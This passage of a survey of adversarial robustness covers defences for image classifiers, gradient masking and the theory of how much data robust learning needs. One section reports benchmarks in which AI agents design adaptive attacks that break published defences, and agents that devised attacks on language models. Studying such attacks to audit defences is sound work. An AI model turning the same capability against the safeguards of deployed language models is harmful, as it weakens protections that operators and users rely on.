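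Diffusion features still seem to have some real robustness. Huang and colleagues fixed the noise so that randomness could not interfere with the attack, and the features resisted small changes to the image better than an ordinarily trained network did. Against larger changes, they were much less robust than adversarially trained networks. Some other defences use the diffusion model itself as the classifier, by checking which class label lets it reconstruct the image best. The computation this requires grows with the number of classes, so a full test on ImageNet is impractical and their robustness there is hard to judge.

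*Ensemble everything everywhere*, a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, feeds an image to a network at several noisy resolutions and combines predictions from different layers. It attracted attention partly because attacks on it produced image changes that looked to people like the target class. Later that year, a team including Carlini and Tramèr traced much of the defence's apparent robustness to gradient masking, caused by its randomness and the way it combined predictions. They removed most of that robustness with standard adaptive techniques.

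### AI agents as attackers

Audits will lag behind new defences if designing an adaptive attack takes an expert. AutoAdvExBench measures whether AI agents can design these attacks instead. It contains 51 implementations from the 46 papers whose code Carlini and colleagues could run, and 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

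Carlini and colleagues gave their agent four tasks in order: run the defence on an image, make it differentiable, carry out a one-step attack, and extend that to PGD. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first task for 31 of the 51 real implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack, when the agent had to get unfamiliar research code to run and find substitutes for steps without gradients. None of the models in that version of the study broke any of the 16 defences written in an early release of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that the release did not have.

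Gradient masking also stopped agents that had solved the programming problems. In one case, a model used the sum of the input pixels as a made-up gradient for a non-differentiable step. The code ran, but the gradient gave the attack no useful direction. Giving the models a published attack on the same defence did not help much, which suggests that they were not simply recalling known attacks.

The scores rose within months. In the July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, and a combination of agents broke 37%. On the simplified defences, which were course exercises, the two Claude models scored 79% and 75%, so these revealed little of the difference between them. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what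 current agents can do.

The benchmark counts a defence as broken if its accuracy falls from 90% to 44%, even if a better attack would take it to zero, so an agent does not have to find the defence's true robust accuracy. But the first version's attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so researchers could afford to run them on every new defence before publication.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than thirty existing methods. This weakens the claim that only people can design adaptive attacks.

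## Proofs for particular data distributions: when robustness needs more examples

Adversarial training works much better on a network's training images than on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that resisted PGD on nearly all its training images but only 47% of test images. They suggested that the dataset may be too small to train a robust network by any method.

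The proof that robustness needs more examples uses artificial data with a chosen distribution, because nobody can write down the distribution that photographs like those in CIFAR-10 come from. The main theorem covers every possible learning algorithm, but only for that kind of artificial data.

### Two classes of noisy points

In the Gaussian model, each input is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, with equal probability. The positive class is centred at a point θ and the negative class at −θ. Every coordinate also gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

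$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The length of θ is $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate of θ has size 1. The noise can be much larger, up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$. With 10,000 coordinates, $d^{1/4}$ is 10, so a single coordinate of an example gives very little information about the example's class.

Together, the coordinates carry a lot of information about the label. Suppose a learner uses a single example as the weights of a linear classifier, $w = yx$, and classifies a new input by the sign of $w^\top x$. The part of this score that comes from θ has size about $d$, while the noise mostly cancels and has a typical size of about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$. The signal is larger than the noise when $\sigma^2$ is well below $\sqrt d$, which gives the limit of $d^{1/4}$ on $\sigma$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that within this limit, with high probability, one example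 is enough for a clean error of at most 1%.

Robustness to L∞ changes takes more. The same rule, averaged over $n$ examples, gives

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i .$$

Schmidt and colleagues show that this classifier has a robust error of at most 1% once $n$ reaches a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, for budgets up to $\varepsilon = 1/4$. They also show that no learner can succeed with much less data. If $n$ is below a smaller constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, and the noise is of order $d^{1/4}$, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 1/2, close to that of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

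For a fixed budget, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as the square root of the dimension, while one example is always enough for accuracy. A robust classifier exists whatever the dimension, but the additional examples are needed to find it.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the bound

The proof assumes that θ is unknown and drawn at random, with each coordinate from a standard Gaussian. Without an assumption like this, the theorem would be false, because a learner with the right θ built in would need no examples.

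After seeing $n$ examples, the best estimate of θ is their average $\bar z$ (with the negative examples flipped), shrunk towards zero to allow for the noise:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z$$

Given only the data, a new positive example follows a Gaussian centred at $\hat\theta$ and a new negative example follows a Gaussian with the same covariance centred at $-\hat\theta$, so the data show no difference between the classes except their centres.

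If every coordinate of $\hat\theta$ is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract $\hat\theta$ from each positive example and add it to each negative one. Both classes are then centred at zero with the same spread, so any classifier, linear or not, gets half the examples wrong on average.

How many examples does it take to escape this attack? A coordinate of $\hat\theta$ has a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, or about $\sqrt n/\sigma$ when $n$ is small. The largest of $d$ such coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times bigger. The attack therefore works while

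$$\frac{\sqrt n}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\log d} \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{2\log d}.$$

Substituting $\sigma^2$ of order $\sqrt d$ gives the theorem, apart from the constant. The published version uses 8 instead of 2 so that the result holds with high probability.

The attacker here is weaker than a white-box attacker because it needs the training data but not the classifier, and it makes the same change to every example of a class. The perturbation therefore transfers between all classifiers trained on those examples, as perturbations often do between real networks.

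### A worked example with 10,000 coordinates

Take $d = 10{,}000$, σ = 6 and ε = 0.25, and let every coordinate of θ be 1. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the score of a correctly labelled example, $y\,w^\top x$, is Gaussian with mean $w^\top\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. An L∞ attacker can lower it by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. So

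$$\text{robust error} = \Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{w^\top\theta - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Setting ε to zero gives the clean error.

With one example, each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 6. The three quantities in the formula are then close to these values:

- $w^\top\theta$ is the sum of the weights, about 10,000.
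- $\|w\|_2$ is about $\sqrt{10{,}000\times(1+36)}$, or 608.
- $\|w\|_1$ is about 48,500, since a Gaussian variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 6 has an average absolute value of 4.85.

The clean error is Φ(−10,000/3,650) = Φ(−2.74), or 0.3%. The attacker can lower the score by 0.25 × 48,500 ≈ 12,100, which is more than the average score of 10,000. The robust error is Φ(2,100/3,650) = Φ(0.58), or 72%, which is worse than always giving the same answer.

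Averaging more examples shrinks the noise in the weights to 6/√n:

| Examples | Sum of absolute weights | Length of $w$ | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,500 | 608 | 0.3% | 72% |
| 4 | 25,300 | 316 | under 0.00001% | 2.6% |
| 25 | 12,700 | 156 | negligible | under one in a trillion |

These are typical values. With one example, the sum of the weights varies by about 600 from draw to draw, and the robust error is usually between 66% and 77%.

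The noise in the weights has little effect on clean accuracy because it is unrelated to the noise in a new input, so most of it cancels. The attacker prevents this cancellation by giving each input change the same sign as its corresponding weight, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example. Here, however, most of the weight the attacker exploits is noise that comes from having too little data.

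The gap in this example is small, four examples against one, but it grows with the dimension. With 100 million coordinates and σ = 60, which keeps σ at $0.6\,d^{1/4}$, one example still gives a clean error of 0.3%. The averaging rule now needs about 150 examples to bring the robust error down to 50%, compared with one or two in the smaller example. The data requirement has grown about 100-fold for a 10,000-fold increase in dimension, which is consistent with growth as the square root of the dimension.

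The table describes one learning rule, and the lower bound for all rules is much weaker at this size. Its formula gives $0.25^2\times 36/(8\log 10{,}000)$, or 0.03 examples, so it rules out no sample size. If σ stays at $0.6\,d^{1/4}$ and ε at 0.25, the formula rules out learning from a single example only once there are about 39 million coordinates. Even the sharper expression inside the proof needs about 1.2 million coordinates to give the attack on $\hat\theta$ a success rate of one half, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The theorem describes how the requirement grows, but its constants are too loose for estimating how many photographs are needed in practice.

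### Black-and-white data and the thresholding trick

By 2018 adversarially trained networks had reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST, far more than on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues looked for an explanation in MNIST's pixels, most of which are almost fully black or white.

In their Bernoulli model, every coordinate is +1 or −1. The positive class has a prototype θ, also made of +1s and −1s, and the negative class has −θ. Each coordinate of an example matches its class prototype with probability $1/2+\tau$, where τ is of order $d^{-1/4}$, so a match is only slightly more likely than chance. One training example is again enough for 1% clean error.

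The robustness gap returns for linear classifiers. Any algorithm that outputs a linear classifier has a robust error close to 1/2 if it is given fewer than about $\varepsilon^2 d/\log d$ examples. This bound has $d$ where the Gaussian bound has $\sqrt d$, but the relevant budgets are also smaller. Beyond ε = 3τ, no linear classifier has a robust error below 1/6, however much data it is trained on, so the relevant budgets are of order $d^{-1/4}$ and $\varepsilon^2 d$ is at most of order $\sqrt d$.

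A classifier that is only slightly non-linear removes the gap. It first replaces each coordinate with +1 if it is zero or more and with −1 if it is negative. An attacker with a budget below 1 can reduce a +1 to 0.01, for example, but can't change its sign, so this step restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has the same error with an attacker as without one.

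For example, let $d$ be 10,000 and τ be 0.08, so that each coordinate matches its prototype 58% of the time. A linear classifier learned from one example gives a new example an average score of 256 with a standard deviation of about 99, so its clean error is about 0.5%. An attacker with a budget of 0.08 can lower that score by 800. A linear classifier whose weights are the true prototype has an average score of 1,600, but a budget of 0.16 is enough to reduce that to zero. Thresholding the input first keeps the one-example classifier's robust error at 0.5%, even for a budget of 0.99.

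Thresholding doesn't help in the Gaussian model, because coordinates can take any value and many are so close to zero that a small change can flip their sign. The lower bound for Gaussian data also holds for non-linear classifiers. Two distributions can therefore be equally easy to learn accurately but need very different amounts of data for robustness.

### Testing the prediction on MNIST

If this explains why MNIST is easy, then building thresholding into a network should reduce the data it needs on MNIST and do little on CIFAR-10, where intermediate values are common. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed filters:

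$$\max(x-\varepsilon_f,\,0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(1-x-\varepsilon_f,\,0)$$

With $\varepsilon_f = 0.1$, the first filter outputs zero for a black pixel, even if an attacker raises that pixel to 0.1. The second does the same for white pixels. The researchers then trained networks on MNIST subsets of different sizes, with and without the filters, and measured accuracy under PGD.

As predicted, the networks with filters reached good robust accuracy from significantly fewer images. At a budget of 0.1, adding the filters gave nearly the best robustness then known, with no other change to the network or its training. On CIFAR-10 the filters made no significant difference, which was also predicted.

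The filters are softer than the operation in the theorem. When an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.1, the second filter's output falls from 0.9 to 0.8, so part of the change gets through. This helps the test because at least one filter responds at every pixel value, so the attacker's gradient does not vanish as it does behind a rounding step. Still, 20 steps of PGD is a weak test by later standards, and an attack designed to target the filters might have shown the network to be less robust.

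An unmodified network could have learned these filters by itself, and Madry and colleagues had found that adversarially trained MNIST networks do learn something like them. Fixing the filters in advance only reduces what the network can represent, but it helps because the network no longer needs training images to learn them.

### Sharper results for Gaussian data

The averaging rule works in the example above partly because every coordinate of θ is equally useful. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) covers any class centre μ, any covariance and a wide range of distance measures, including L2 and L∞.

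The proofs start from the best possible robust classifier. When the noise is equally large in every coordinate, the attacker does the most damage by shifting each class as far towards the other as the budget allows. The best defence is to classify as if the classes had already moved. Under L∞, this means shrinking the magnitude of each coordinate of μ by ε and ignoring coordinates whose magnitude is below ε.

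Clean accuracy is a poor guide to the best achievable robust accuracy. Suppose the data have 10,000 coordinates, the noise in each has standard deviation 1, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.06. If every coordinate of μ is 0.06, the best clean error is about one in a billion, but the attacker can cancel the whole difference between the classes, so the best robust error is 1/2. If μ instead has 6 in its first coordinate and zeros elsewhere, the best clean error is the same, but the attacker can barely raise it.

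With enough data, the averaging rule converges to μ, which gives the best classifier when there is no attacker but not necessarily the best robust one. In one of Dan and colleagues' simulations, with 50 coordinates and an attack budget of 0.1, μ is 1.1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the others. The best robust classifier uses only the first coordinate and has a robust error of 15.9%. The averaging rule keeps some weight on the other 49, all of which the attacker can neutralise, and its robust error never falls below 19.9%. Dan and colleagues instead estimate μ and the covariance from the data and compute the best robust classifier for those estimates. Its robust error approaches the best achievable as the amount of data grows.

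They prove that this method is close to optimal. Its excess error, meaning its robust error minus the best achievable, shrinks roughly as

$$e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac{d}{n},$$

where $r$ is the distance between the class centres after the attacker has moved them, in units of the noise. No method can do better by more than lower-order factors. Ordinary classification obeys the same law, with $r$ measured before the attack, so an attacker raises the excess error by making $r$ smaller.

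With noise of 1, an L2 attack with budget $\varepsilon$ multiplies the excess error by roughly $e^{\varepsilon\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon^2/2}$. When $\mu$ has length 6, this factor is 1.8 for a budget of 0.1 and about 245 for a budget of 1. Because excess error is inversely proportional to $n$, the learner needs that many times as many examples. When both the class separation and the budget grow with the dimension $d$, the factor is exponential in $d$.

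### Data with a clear gap between the classes

Gaussian classes always overlap a little, and an attacker makes the overlap worse, so even the best classifier makes more errors under attack. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, point out that the earlier results showing that robustness needs more data depend on this difference between the best robust error and the best clean error. They argue that real tasks tend to have well-separated classes, so they study data that some linear classifier can classify without error, even under attack.

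A gap remains if the separation is only just wide enough. For every learning algorithm and every number of examples $n$, there is a distribution on which the expected robust error is at least a constant times $d/n$. On the same distribution, a standard method that places the boundary as far as possible from both classes has a clean error of order $1/n$. Halving the error takes twice as many examples in both cases, but the robust learner needs about $d$ times as many examples to reach the same error.

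The reason is geometric. If the straight corridor between two clouds of points in a plane is exactly twice as wide as the attacker's reach, any line down the corridor, even a slightly tilted one, separates the clouds, but only the centre line is also robust. To find it, the learner needs examples at the edges of the corridor, and in $d$ dimensions the number it needs grows with $d$.

If the corridor is wider than the attacker needs by some margin γ, many boundaries are robust and the extra cost can disappear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this with a simple form of adversarial training. The algorithm goes through the examples one at a time and finds the worst allowed change to each. If the current classifier gets the changed example wrong, the algorithm adds it to the weights, with its sign flipped for the negative class. The expected robust error is of order

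$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\gamma^2 n},$$

where Δ is the diameter of the data, including everywhere the attacker can move it. If Δ is 10 times γ, the error is of order $100/n$, and if Δ is 100 times γ, it is of order $10{,}000/n$.

The formula does not contain $d$, but Δ can depend on $d$ when the attack is L∞. Δ and γ are Euclidean lengths, and a change of ε in every coordinate has length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this is the 1.74 calculated earlier, which is small compared with the largest possible distance between two images, about 55. It is harder to know γ. These results are for linear classifiers, with a partial extension to kernel methods, which are linear after a fixed transformation of the input. They do not show how much spare margin a deep network has on photographs.

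### When more data makes a model worse

Known proofs show that more training examples can also worsen an adversarially trained model's performance on unaltered inputs, but none shows that more data increases its robust error.

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares adversarial and ordinary training on the same Gaussian data. Both methods choose weights between −W and W to minimise a linear loss, $-y\,w^\top x$, and the paper studies the gap between their losses on new, unaltered examples. As training data increases, this gap widens and then narrows if the perturbation budget is smaller than the class means, but keeps widening towards a fixed limit if the budget is larger.

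In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) study the adversarially trained model on its own and describe three regimes. With a weak attacker, the model's clean loss falls as the training data grows. With a strong attacker, whose budget is at least as large as the class means, the loss eventually rises and does not fall again. With a budget just below the class means, they report that the loss falls, rises and then falls again.

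The result for intermediate budgets depends on a mistake in the formula for the trained weights, which Min and colleagues take from the earlier paper. For one coordinate with training average $u$, adversarial training minimises $-wu+\varepsilon|w|$. When $u$ is smaller than ε, the formula gives a weight of maximum size with the wrong sign. For $u=0.5$, ε = 0.9 and W = 1, it gives $w=-1$, with a training loss of 1.4. The correct solution is a weight of zero, which ignores the coordinate and has a loss of 0.

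The table shows the expected clean loss for one coordinate with mean 1 and noise 2, the values used in their illustration. Lower is better, and −1 is the best possible.

| Examples | ε = 0.9, published formula | ε = 0.9, corrected | ε = 1.5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −0.34 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| 16 | −0.20 | −0.58 | −0.16 |
| 100 | −0.38 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| 400 | −0.68 | −0.84 | 0.00 |

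With the correct weights, the loss falls steadily at every budget below the class mean, without the rise in the middle. The strong-attacker result still holds, but the effect is weaker. With more data, the learner more reliably sets the weight to zero because the coordinate is not worth using under attack, and so it loses a feature that would have helped on clean inputs. The correction exactly halves the difference that Chen and colleagues study, so their account of when it widens and narrows still holds.

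Min and colleagues also study a Manhattan model, in which points lie in $N$ columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative one at −μ. The classifier sets a boundary height for each column. In columns with no training data, the boundary stays at zero and classifies both points correctly. If the attack budget is more than 2μ, training protects a positive example by lowering its column's boundary below the negative point, which is then misclassified. Each new column that appears in the training data therefore adds errors. With ten columns, the expected clean error is 5% after one training example and 33% after ten.

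An attacker with this budget can move a positive point past where the negative one sits, so no classifier could be robust on both. Benchmarks avoid such budgets by design. Two of their simulations are more relevant, one with a simple threshold classifier and one with a support vector machine, a standard linear method. In both, clean error rose with more data at some budgets below the class means, and for the support vector machine it did not fall again over the range they tested. But these problems have only one or two dimensions, so they give little reason to expect the same of a deep network at 8/255.

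### How real images could escape the lower bound

Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why photographs might need less data than the Gaussian theorem suggests. The first is that real images may be less noisy than the model assumes. The lower bound is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so dividing $\sigma$ by 10 divides the bound by 100. In the worked example, when $\sigma$ is reduced from 6 to 1, the averaging rule needs only one example to be robust, with negligible error.

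The other is prior knowledge. The theorem applies to learners that must work for most possible values of θ, but real classes may occupy a small, recognisable part of that range. Suppose the learner in the worked example already knows that all the coordinates of θ are equal. It then has to learn only their common sign, which it can get from the sum of one example's coordinates. Giving every coordinate the same weight leaves a robust error of Φ(−12.5), effectively zero, with σ still at 6.

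Convolutional networks already contain some knowledge of this kind, because they apply the same filters across the whole image. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building in more such knowledge could reduce the data needed for robustness, as the fixed filters did on MNIST. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) shows that much of the extra data does not need labels, which could make it cheaper to collect.

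## Proofs for every data distribution: when robustness costs no extra examples

The Gaussian theorem of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every learning algorithm but only one kind of data. Learning theorists more often want a guarantee that holds for every data distribution. Under such a guarantee, learning a robust classifier takes at most a constant factor more examples than learning an accurate one. Until August 2026, the best known guarantee for robust learning could require exponentially more.

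### PAC learning, VC dimension and robust training

In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner receives $n$ independent examples from an unknown distribution and outputs a classifier. For every distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the classifier's error must be at most α above the lowest error in a fixed class of classifiers. The realisable case assumes that some classifier in the class makes no errors, and the agnostic case drops this assumption.

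The VC dimension $d$ of a class measures its size as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line, which label every number from $t$ upwards as positive, have $d=1$ because they can give one number either label but cannot make the lower of two numbers positive and the higher one negative. For linear classifiers like those in the Gaussian model, $d$ equals the number of coordinates.

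The dual VC dimension $d^*$ is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. It is the largest number of classifiers for which every combination of answers occurs at some input. For thresholds it is 1, because no number can be above the higher of two thresholds and below the lower one. In general $d^*$ can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$, but for linear classifiers it is close to $d$.

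A proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper learner may output anything. For example, if the class is straight-line classifiers in a plane, a learner that outputs the majority vote of three of them is improper, because the vote can have a bent boundary.

Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) picks the classifier in the class $H$ that an attacker can fool on the fewest training examples:

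$$\hat h \in \arg\min_{h\in H}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x'\in U(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[h(x')\neq y_i]$$

$U(x)$ is the set of inputs that the attacker can turn $x$ into. Suppose each classifier is a threshold on the real line, the attacker can move an input by up to 0.1, and the training set has a negative example at 0.3 and a positive one at 0.7. RERM picks a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Ordinary training might pick 0.35, and an attacker could then move the negative example across the threshold to 0.4. Adversarial training approximates RERM by using PGD to search $U(x)$ and replacing the count of errors with a smooth loss.

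### A class that defeats every proper learner

For ordinary learning, picking any classifier in the class with the fewest training errors is close to optimal. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that the robust version of this rule can fail however many examples it has. They built a class with $d=1$ that no proper learner, meaning one that must pick its classifier from the class, can learn robustly.

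For a given $n$, the construction starts with $3n$ inputs, all labelled "positive" and too far apart for an attacker to turn two of them into the same point. For every choice of $n$ of these inputs, the class has one classifier that is vulnerable on exactly those $n$. Near each of them, the classifier labels one point negative that no other classifier in the class labels negative. It labels everything else positive.

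This class has VC dimension 1. No pair of points can receive all four possible labellings. If the same classifier labels both points negative, every other classifier labels both positive, so no classifier gives them different labels. If different classifiers label them negative, no classifier labels both negative.

Now suppose the data come from only $2n$ of the inputs, chosen at random. One classifier is vulnerable only on the $n$ inputs that never occur, so its robust error is zero, but the learner cannot tell which classifier it is. With $n=1{,}000$, the learner sees at most 1,000 of the 2,000 inputs that occur, so at least half of the inputs it has not seen can also occur. A proper learner has to pick a classifier with 1,000 vulnerable inputs. Even if it has seen none of them, about 500 will be among the 2,000 that occur, so its expected robust error is at least 25%, although every classifier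 in the class has zero clean error. Montasser and colleagues combined such classes for every $n$ into one class, still with $d=1$, for which no number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

An improper learner can avoid the problem by taking a majority vote of any three different classifiers in the $3n$-input construction. No two of these classifiers mislabel the same point, so the vote is correct on every point.

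Montasser and colleagues also proved that some improper learner works for every class with a finite VC dimension and every kind of attacker. Their learner uses boosting, which trains classifiers one after another, each concentrating on points that earlier ones got wrong, and then takes a vote. The number of examples in their guarantee grows with $d\cdot d^*$, which can be exponential in $d$ and can reach 20,470 for $d=10$. They left open whether a better learner or a better analysis could make this linear in $d$.

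### Bagging robust classifiers

Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, trains many classifiers on random samples of the same training set and takes their majority vote. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) proved that bagging RERMs is enough to achieve linear sample complexity. Each round picks a random length $t$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$, draws $t$ examples with replacement from the first $t$ in the training set, and runs RERM on them.

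The vote helps because an attacker must find a single change to the input that fools at least half of the RERMs. Even if every RERM can be fooled near a given input, each may require a different change. Montasser proved that, on average over new inputs, the most damaging single change fools only a share of roughly $d/n$ of the RERMs.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reached the same result independently in September and also settled the agnostic case. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability one half. The full version runs RERM on all $2^n$ subsets of the training set. In the agnostic case, they use held-out data to choose the share of votes needed to label an input positive, because a fixed threshold of one half is too crude.

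The table gives the order of the number of examples needed, leaving out constants and the term for δ:

| Result | Realisable case | Agnostic case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | $d/\alpha$ | $d/\alpha^2$ |
| Robust learning, 2019 | $d\,d^*/\alpha$, with logarithmic factors | $d\,d^*/\alpha^2$, with logarithmic factors |
| Robust learning, August 2026 | $d/\alpha$ | $d/\alpha^2$, with logarithmic factors |
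| Robust learning, September 2026 | $d/\alpha$ | $d/\alpha^2$ |

With δ included, the September bounds are of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\alpha$ and $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\alpha^2$. They hold for every $U$, so they don't depend on the attacker's budget. No bound that holds for all attackers can improve on them by more than a constant factor, because one possible attacker leaves every input unchanged, which makes robust learning the same as ordinary learning.

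### The counting argument

The main step of Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof in the realisable case takes about a page. They start with a training set of $n$ examples that some classifier in the class gets right under every attack. For each example, they run binomial bagging on the other $n-1$ and check whether an attacker can make the vote misclassify the one left out. The claim is that the number of failures, $q$, is at most $60d$, however large $n$ is.

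For each failure $i$, fix one changed input $z_i$ on which the vote is wrong. The vote used the subsets that leave out example $i$, which are half of all $2^n$ subsets. At least half of their classifiers must be wrong at $z_i$, which is at least a quarter of all $2^n$ classifiers. This is true for every failure, so the average classifier is wrong at at least a quarter of the $q$ points. At least one in 16 of the classifiers must therefore be wrong at $q/5$ points or more, because otherwise the average would be below a quarter.

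The VC dimension limits how many different patterns of mistakes these classifiers can make. On $q$ points, a class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most about $(eq/d)^d$ patterns, a number that grows only polynomially with $q$. Some single pattern, with at least $q/5$ mistakes, must therefore come from at least

$$\frac{2^n}{16\,(eq/d)^d}$$

different subsets.

But few subsets can produce it. If a subset keeps example $i$, RERM classifies every allowed change to that example correctly, including $z_i$. A subset whose classifier is wrong at $q/5$ of the points must therefore leave out all $q/5$ of the corresponding examples, and at most $2^{n-q/5}$ subsets do so. Putting the two counts together gives

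$$2^{q/5} \le 16\,(eq/d)^d.$$

The left side grows exponentially with $q$ and soon overtakes the right. For $d=1$ and $q=60$, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,600, so 60 failures are impossible. For larger $d$, the same comparison rules out more than $60d$ failures.

An example left out of the training set is no different from a new one, so the expected robust error of a vote trained on $n-1$ examples is at most $60d/n$. With $d=10$ and 60,000 examples, this bound is 1%. Combining votes trained on the first part of the data, using parts of different lengths, turns this bound on the average into one that holds with high probability.

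### How both kinds of proof can be right

The Gaussian theorem and the 2026 theorems do not contradict each other, because they compare different things. A PAC bound describes the worst distribution, on which even ordinary learning needs many examples. Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, of which one, chosen at random, is 1 and the rest are 0, and the label depends on which coordinate is 1. A linear classifier can give each of the 10,000 inputs any label, so the label of one input gives no information about the labels of the others. The learner needs about 39,000 examples to reduce its clean error to 1%.

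On the same data, robustness against small L2 changes requires no extra examples. A classifier with weights of +1 and −1 gives every input a score of +1 or −1, and an attacker limited to an L2 change of 0.005 can move the score by only 0.5. The learner can robustly classify any input it has seen, so 39,000 examples are also enough for 1% robust error.

The Gaussian model with the same number of coordinates is far easier, as the table shows for a fixed attack budget:

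| Data, for linear classifiers | Examples for accuracy | Examples for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Worst distribution | order $d$ | order $d$ |
| Gaussian model | 1 | order $\sqrt d$, up to a logarithm |

Both numbers in the bottom row are far below $d$, so a bound of order $d$ is too loose to show the difference between them. In the worked Gaussian case, 25 training examples gave a negligible robust error, but the PAC guarantee becomes useful only with many more than 10,000.

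Robust learning therefore needs no extra examples on the hardest data, though it does need more on some easier data. The separated data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied fit the same pattern. On their hard distribution, robust error falls as $d/n$ and clean error as $1/n$. The new theorems prove that the best learner's robust error is at most of order $d/n$ on every distribution of this separable kind. The claim that robust learning might need exponentially more examples in the worst case is now out of date.

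Robust learning against a particular attacker can even need fewer examples than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues consider a class containing every possible classifier and an attacker who can turn any input into any other. Ordinary learning is impossible because the class has infinite VC dimension. But only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust, and if one such classifier is perfect, a single labelled example is enough to identify it.

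### From the theorems to deep networks

For deep networks, the PAC bounds give very little information about how many images are enough. A network that can fit every possible labelling of its 50,000 training images has, by definition, a VC dimension of at least 50,000. The bound $60d/n$ is then greater than 1, which any classifier satisfies. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) note in *The Price of Robustness* that even in ordinary learning, such bounds do not adequately explain why very large networks do well on new data.

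The proofs also assume exact RERM. The counting argument fails if a classifier can misclassify a perturbed training example. Adversarial training does not rule this out, because PGD can miss perturbations that a stronger attack would find. Nobody has an efficient way to run RERM exactly on a deep network.

Even with exact RERM, a learner may have to run it many times. Montasser's method uses a number of runs proportional to $d^*$, and he proved that some classes require this many. For every $d$, there are classes with $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$ on which any learner limited to $d^*-1$ runs has a robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, no matter how many examples it has. For $d=10$, a learner needs at least 2,047 runs to avoid this. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote over three classifiers can reach the optimal rate.

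The proof of this lower bound uses a class in which, for any $d^*-1$ classifiers that RERM returns, there are two inputs with opposite correct labels that each classifier labels identically. No way of combining the classifiers can then tell the two inputs apart. Natural classes are less extreme, since $d^*$ is about $d$ for linear classifiers and polynomial in $d$ for simple networks with step-function units. Still, adversarially training even a few dozen networks would take a lot of computation, because each one needs about eleven times as much as ordinary training. The networks can at least be trained in parallel, which boosting does not allow.

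Neither 2026 paper tests bagging on real networks. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave for future work whether bagging adversarially trained networks would raise robust accuracy on new images or reduce robust overfitting. No such experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Older experiments suggest that combining networks can improve robustness. In *Strength in Numbers* (2018), an ensemble of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks kept about 49% accuracy under attack, while its most robust member kept 43.9%. One suggested reason is that each network is more confident on the images where it is robust, so its correct answers get more weight in the average. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reports that voting over adversarially trained networks gave the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that time.

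These results do not isolate the effect of training each network on a different random sample, which the proofs rely on. With binomial bagging, each CIFAR-10 network would train on only about 25,000 images, so the vote would first have to make up for weaker networks. The 2018 figures also predate AutoAttack, and a stronger attack might reduce the ensemble's lead.

### Relaxed definitions of robustness

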